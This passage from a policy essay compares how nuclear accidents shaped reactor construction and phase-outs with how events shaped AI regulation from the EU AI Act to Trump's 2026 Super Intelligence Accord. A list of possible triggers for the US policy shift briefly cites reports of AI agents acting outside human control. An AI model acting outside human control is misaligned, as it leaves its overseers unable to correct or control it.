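Only the Chernobyl estimates were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Higher energy consumption was followed by more reactor construction, and countries that had recently started building reactors tended to start more.

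Csereklyei interprets −0.82 to mean that countries would have begun 82 per cent more capacity without Chernobyl. In a logarithmic model the figure would be about 127 per cent, since e^0.82 is about 2.27. But neither percentage is reliable, because in at least half of the yearly observations a country began no reactor at all. If a country goes from none to one reactor of 1,000 megawatts, log S rises from 0 to 6.9. Log S would therefore fall by an average of 0.82 if countries began such a reactor in about 12 fewer years out of every 100 (0.82 ÷ 6.9 ≈ 0.12).

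The model also needs a duration for each accident's effect. Csereklyei tried every combination of durations, 30,504 for each country, and kept the one that fitted best. This can make an effect look more certain than it is, because the same data were used to choose the durations and test the effects. Csereklyei advises caution and calls some of the results highly questionable, such as a lasting effect of the small Swiss accident on construction in China.

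In the United States, the best-fitting effect of Three Mile Island lasted from 1979 to 2009, the last year in the data, so the estimate compares all the years before the accident with all the years after it and includes anything else that changed around 1979. Nuclear growth had already begun to falter in the mid-1970s as demand for electricity grew more slowly, according to the consultancy Rhodium Group. Worldwide, reactor construction starts had fallen sharply from 1977.

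Csereklyei's study separates the effects of accidents from those of demand better than from those of cost. Interest rates and inflation had no significant effect, but complete figures existed only for the United States and South Africa, and the model did not include reactor construction costs.

Controlling for construction costs would create another problem, because accidents raise them. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites research on American reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and later finished. Their median cost was 2.8 times that of earlier plants, because regulators ordered design changes and builders had to redo completed work. Holding cost constant would remove this part of the accident's effect, just as matching viewers of *Contagion* on worry removed any effect of the film on worry. Some of the decline attributed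 to cost may be a delayed result of the accident.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, examined 34 countries and found that reactor growth slowed sharply immediately after Chernobyl. After adjusting for income or for each country's trend, annual growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 1.0 to 1.2 in the average democracy and by about 0.3 in other countries. Growth in democracies had more room to fall because they had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

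Counting reactors when they join the grid weakens the evidence on timing, because reactors take many years to build. One begun in 1977 and finished nine years later would have joined the grid in 1986, so the slump in construction that began in the late 1970s could produce a fall in new reactors at the time of Chernobyl. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which could make a quick effect possible. Still, construction starts are better evidence of what governments and companies decided after the accident.

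Researchers disagree about which accident halted the growth of nuclear power in the United States. *how we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* dates the halt to Three Mile Island, while Makarin and colleagues date it to Chernobyl. Both dates can look right because orders for new reactors stopped long before the last reactors opened.

Makarin and colleagues provide stronger evidence on the mechanism. They analysed 37,203 votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress between 1979 and 2014. Legislators who received more money from fossil-fuel companies voted against nuclear power more often after Chernobyl, but not before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became more likely to speak against nuclear power, even compared with other Labour members, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues. Companies may have given money to legislators who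 were already turning against nuclear power, and speeches do not show that policy changed. Still, both findings suggest that the accident helped people who already had a reason to oppose nuclear power, as the theory of policy windows predicts.

### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

Csereklyei found that the effect of Chernobyl had worn off in some regions after ten to thirty years. By that estimate, policies adopted after 1986 should have been weakening by the 2010s, and several governments have changed theirs since then.

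In February 2025 Japan dropped its aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026 the company that had run the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at another plant, its first restart since the disaster. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that would allow reactors again. Swiss voters approved a ban on new nuclear plants after Fukushima, and their government has since proposed lifting it.

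The Carnegie Endowment reports that the US energy secretary called for a "long-awaited American nuclear renaissance" in February 2025. In May, an executive order directed the nuclear regulator to limit design changes during construction. Such changes were one reason reactors became so expensive after 1979.

These reversals came as Russia's invasion of Ukraine made imported gas expensive and unreliable, climate targets became stricter, and data centres needed more electricity. They therefore do not show that people forgot the accidents. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor operated for decades after the accident, closed in 2019 because of its costs, and is now to reopen because electricity demand has grown, according to Richmond Fed (2025). Ukraine never gave up nuclear power for long. Independence and an economic crisis followed huge antinuclear protests in 1989, and by 2016 reactors supplied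 more than half the country's electricity, as The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes.

Reactor closures have proved more durable than bans on new reactors, which a parliament can quickly repeal. Belgium repealed its ban, but by the end of 2025 it had shut five of its seven reactors. Germany closed its last three in April 2023, a few months late because of the gas shortage, and has not reopened any.

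### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

AI policy lacks a similar range of countries and decades to compare, so the evidence about what caused each decision is weaker. The best evidence comes from the European Union's AI Act, because its successive drafts show what lawmakers intended before and after ChatGPT.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. That draft regulated AI according to its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for models that can serve many purposes. Member states began drafting such rules in late 2021. Their agreed text, dated 6 December 2022, applied certain requirements to general-purpose AI but left the details to a later act. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, too late to have prompted these provisions.

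In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that added duties for companies that build "foundation models", the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The final text, agreed that December, requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. Makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents.

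Officials cited ChatGPT as a reason to regulate AI. In February 2023 Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, told Reuters that it showed AI's risks as well as its opportunities, and therefore the need for solid regulation. The difference between the drafts suggests that ChatGPT and its successors did much to bring about the separate, detailed rules for general-purpose models. Without ChatGPT, the EU would still almost certainly have passed an AI law, and probably one that covered these models.

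This does not show that public alarm produced the rules, because lawmakers had used the chatbot and could see that a law organised around individual uses did not suit it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies to protect, argued against binding rules for the models behind such chatbots. The dispute was mainly about industry and competitiveness, and the governments' positions did not obviously reflect voters' fears.

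### Bletchley and Biden's order

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The day after the extinction statement appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government was looking at the issue "very carefully". He announced the summit a week later and quoted the statement in a speech on 26 October.

But Sunak's interest had begun earlier. In April 2023 his government promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of the meeting mentions existential threats and international cooperation. All three men then signed the statement. It may have partly repeated in public what they had already told him, in which case the summit and the statement share a cause.

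The statement probably helped Sunak justify a summit about extreme risks rather than AI in general. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of possible "catastrophic" harm but was not binding. The lasting result was an institute to test advanced models, which Britain renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It was still publishing research in 2026, long after the summit had left the news. Downs predicted that programmes founded during a period of alarm would survive in this way.

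On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about them and share the results of safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, fraud, jobs and privacy, which the White House had covered in its "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The reporting requirement was new and concerned systems that had appeared since the Blueprint, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 more plausibly influenced that requirement than the parts that followed the existing plan.

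In a London speech during the week of the summit, Vice-President Kamala Harris gave "existential" a wider meaning. If an old man lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, was that not existential for him? Harris used a summit on extreme dangers to draw attention to present harms, although some critics feared that talk of extinction would distract from them.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, as his party's platform had promised. The policy changed because the president changed, not because Americans had become less worried. About half were more concerned than excited in Pew's polls both before and after the revocation. That level of concern was evidently not enough to protect an order that a new president could revoke alone.

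### Trump's change of position in autumn 2026

Trump kept to this course for more than a year and a half. In December 2025 he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws on AI. On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's widely reported resignation, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026).

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026).

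On 3 December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as they had agreed to do. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

This was a clear departure from the administration's earlier policy, and it followed the September warnings closely. General unease about AI cannot explain the timing, since Pew had found almost no change in it for three years. A sudden event is a better candidate, and there were several:

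- safety researchers' warnings;
- reports of AI agents acting outside human control;
- calls from Altman and Amodei to slow down;
- congressional elections on 3 November.

The companies' position may have mattered most. A president who dislikes regulation can easily accept promises that businesses are willing to make. Seven companies had already made voluntary commitments to Biden in July 2023, including a commitment to have outsiders test models before release. In Kingdon's terms, voluntary commitments were a solution that had been ready for three years, and the politics changed. The Accord's drafts would help to test this. If the White House and the companies were negotiating before 8 September, the warnings could have affected the Accord's timing or terms but not its existence.

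Trump's view of regulation changed less than his view of the risk. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The commitments have deadlines but remain voluntary.

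### Voters and the midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. They talked about job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Their choice of subjects suggests that they did not expect the danger of extinction to win many votes. The Argument's poll that summer, in which few voters made AI a priority, supports this interpretation.

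The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favoured safety rules did well. That result is hard to interpret because the Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a group that backed more Democrats would have had a better record even if no voter cared about AI. A fairer test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without these groups' support.

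Concern could still have influenced policy before anyone voted, because politicians respond to what they expect voters to do. Merkel closed reactors two weeks before the vote in Baden-Württemberg, and Trump signed the Accord five weeks before the midterms. Such expectations can be wrong. Merkel's ally still lost, and if Trump hoped to remove AI as an issue, there is no sign in the election result that signing the Accord helped his party.

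Transformer thought the election result had made strong AI legislation much more likely, and WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. If a law follows, the election will have created the opportunity, although most people voted on other issues. Any bill would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.
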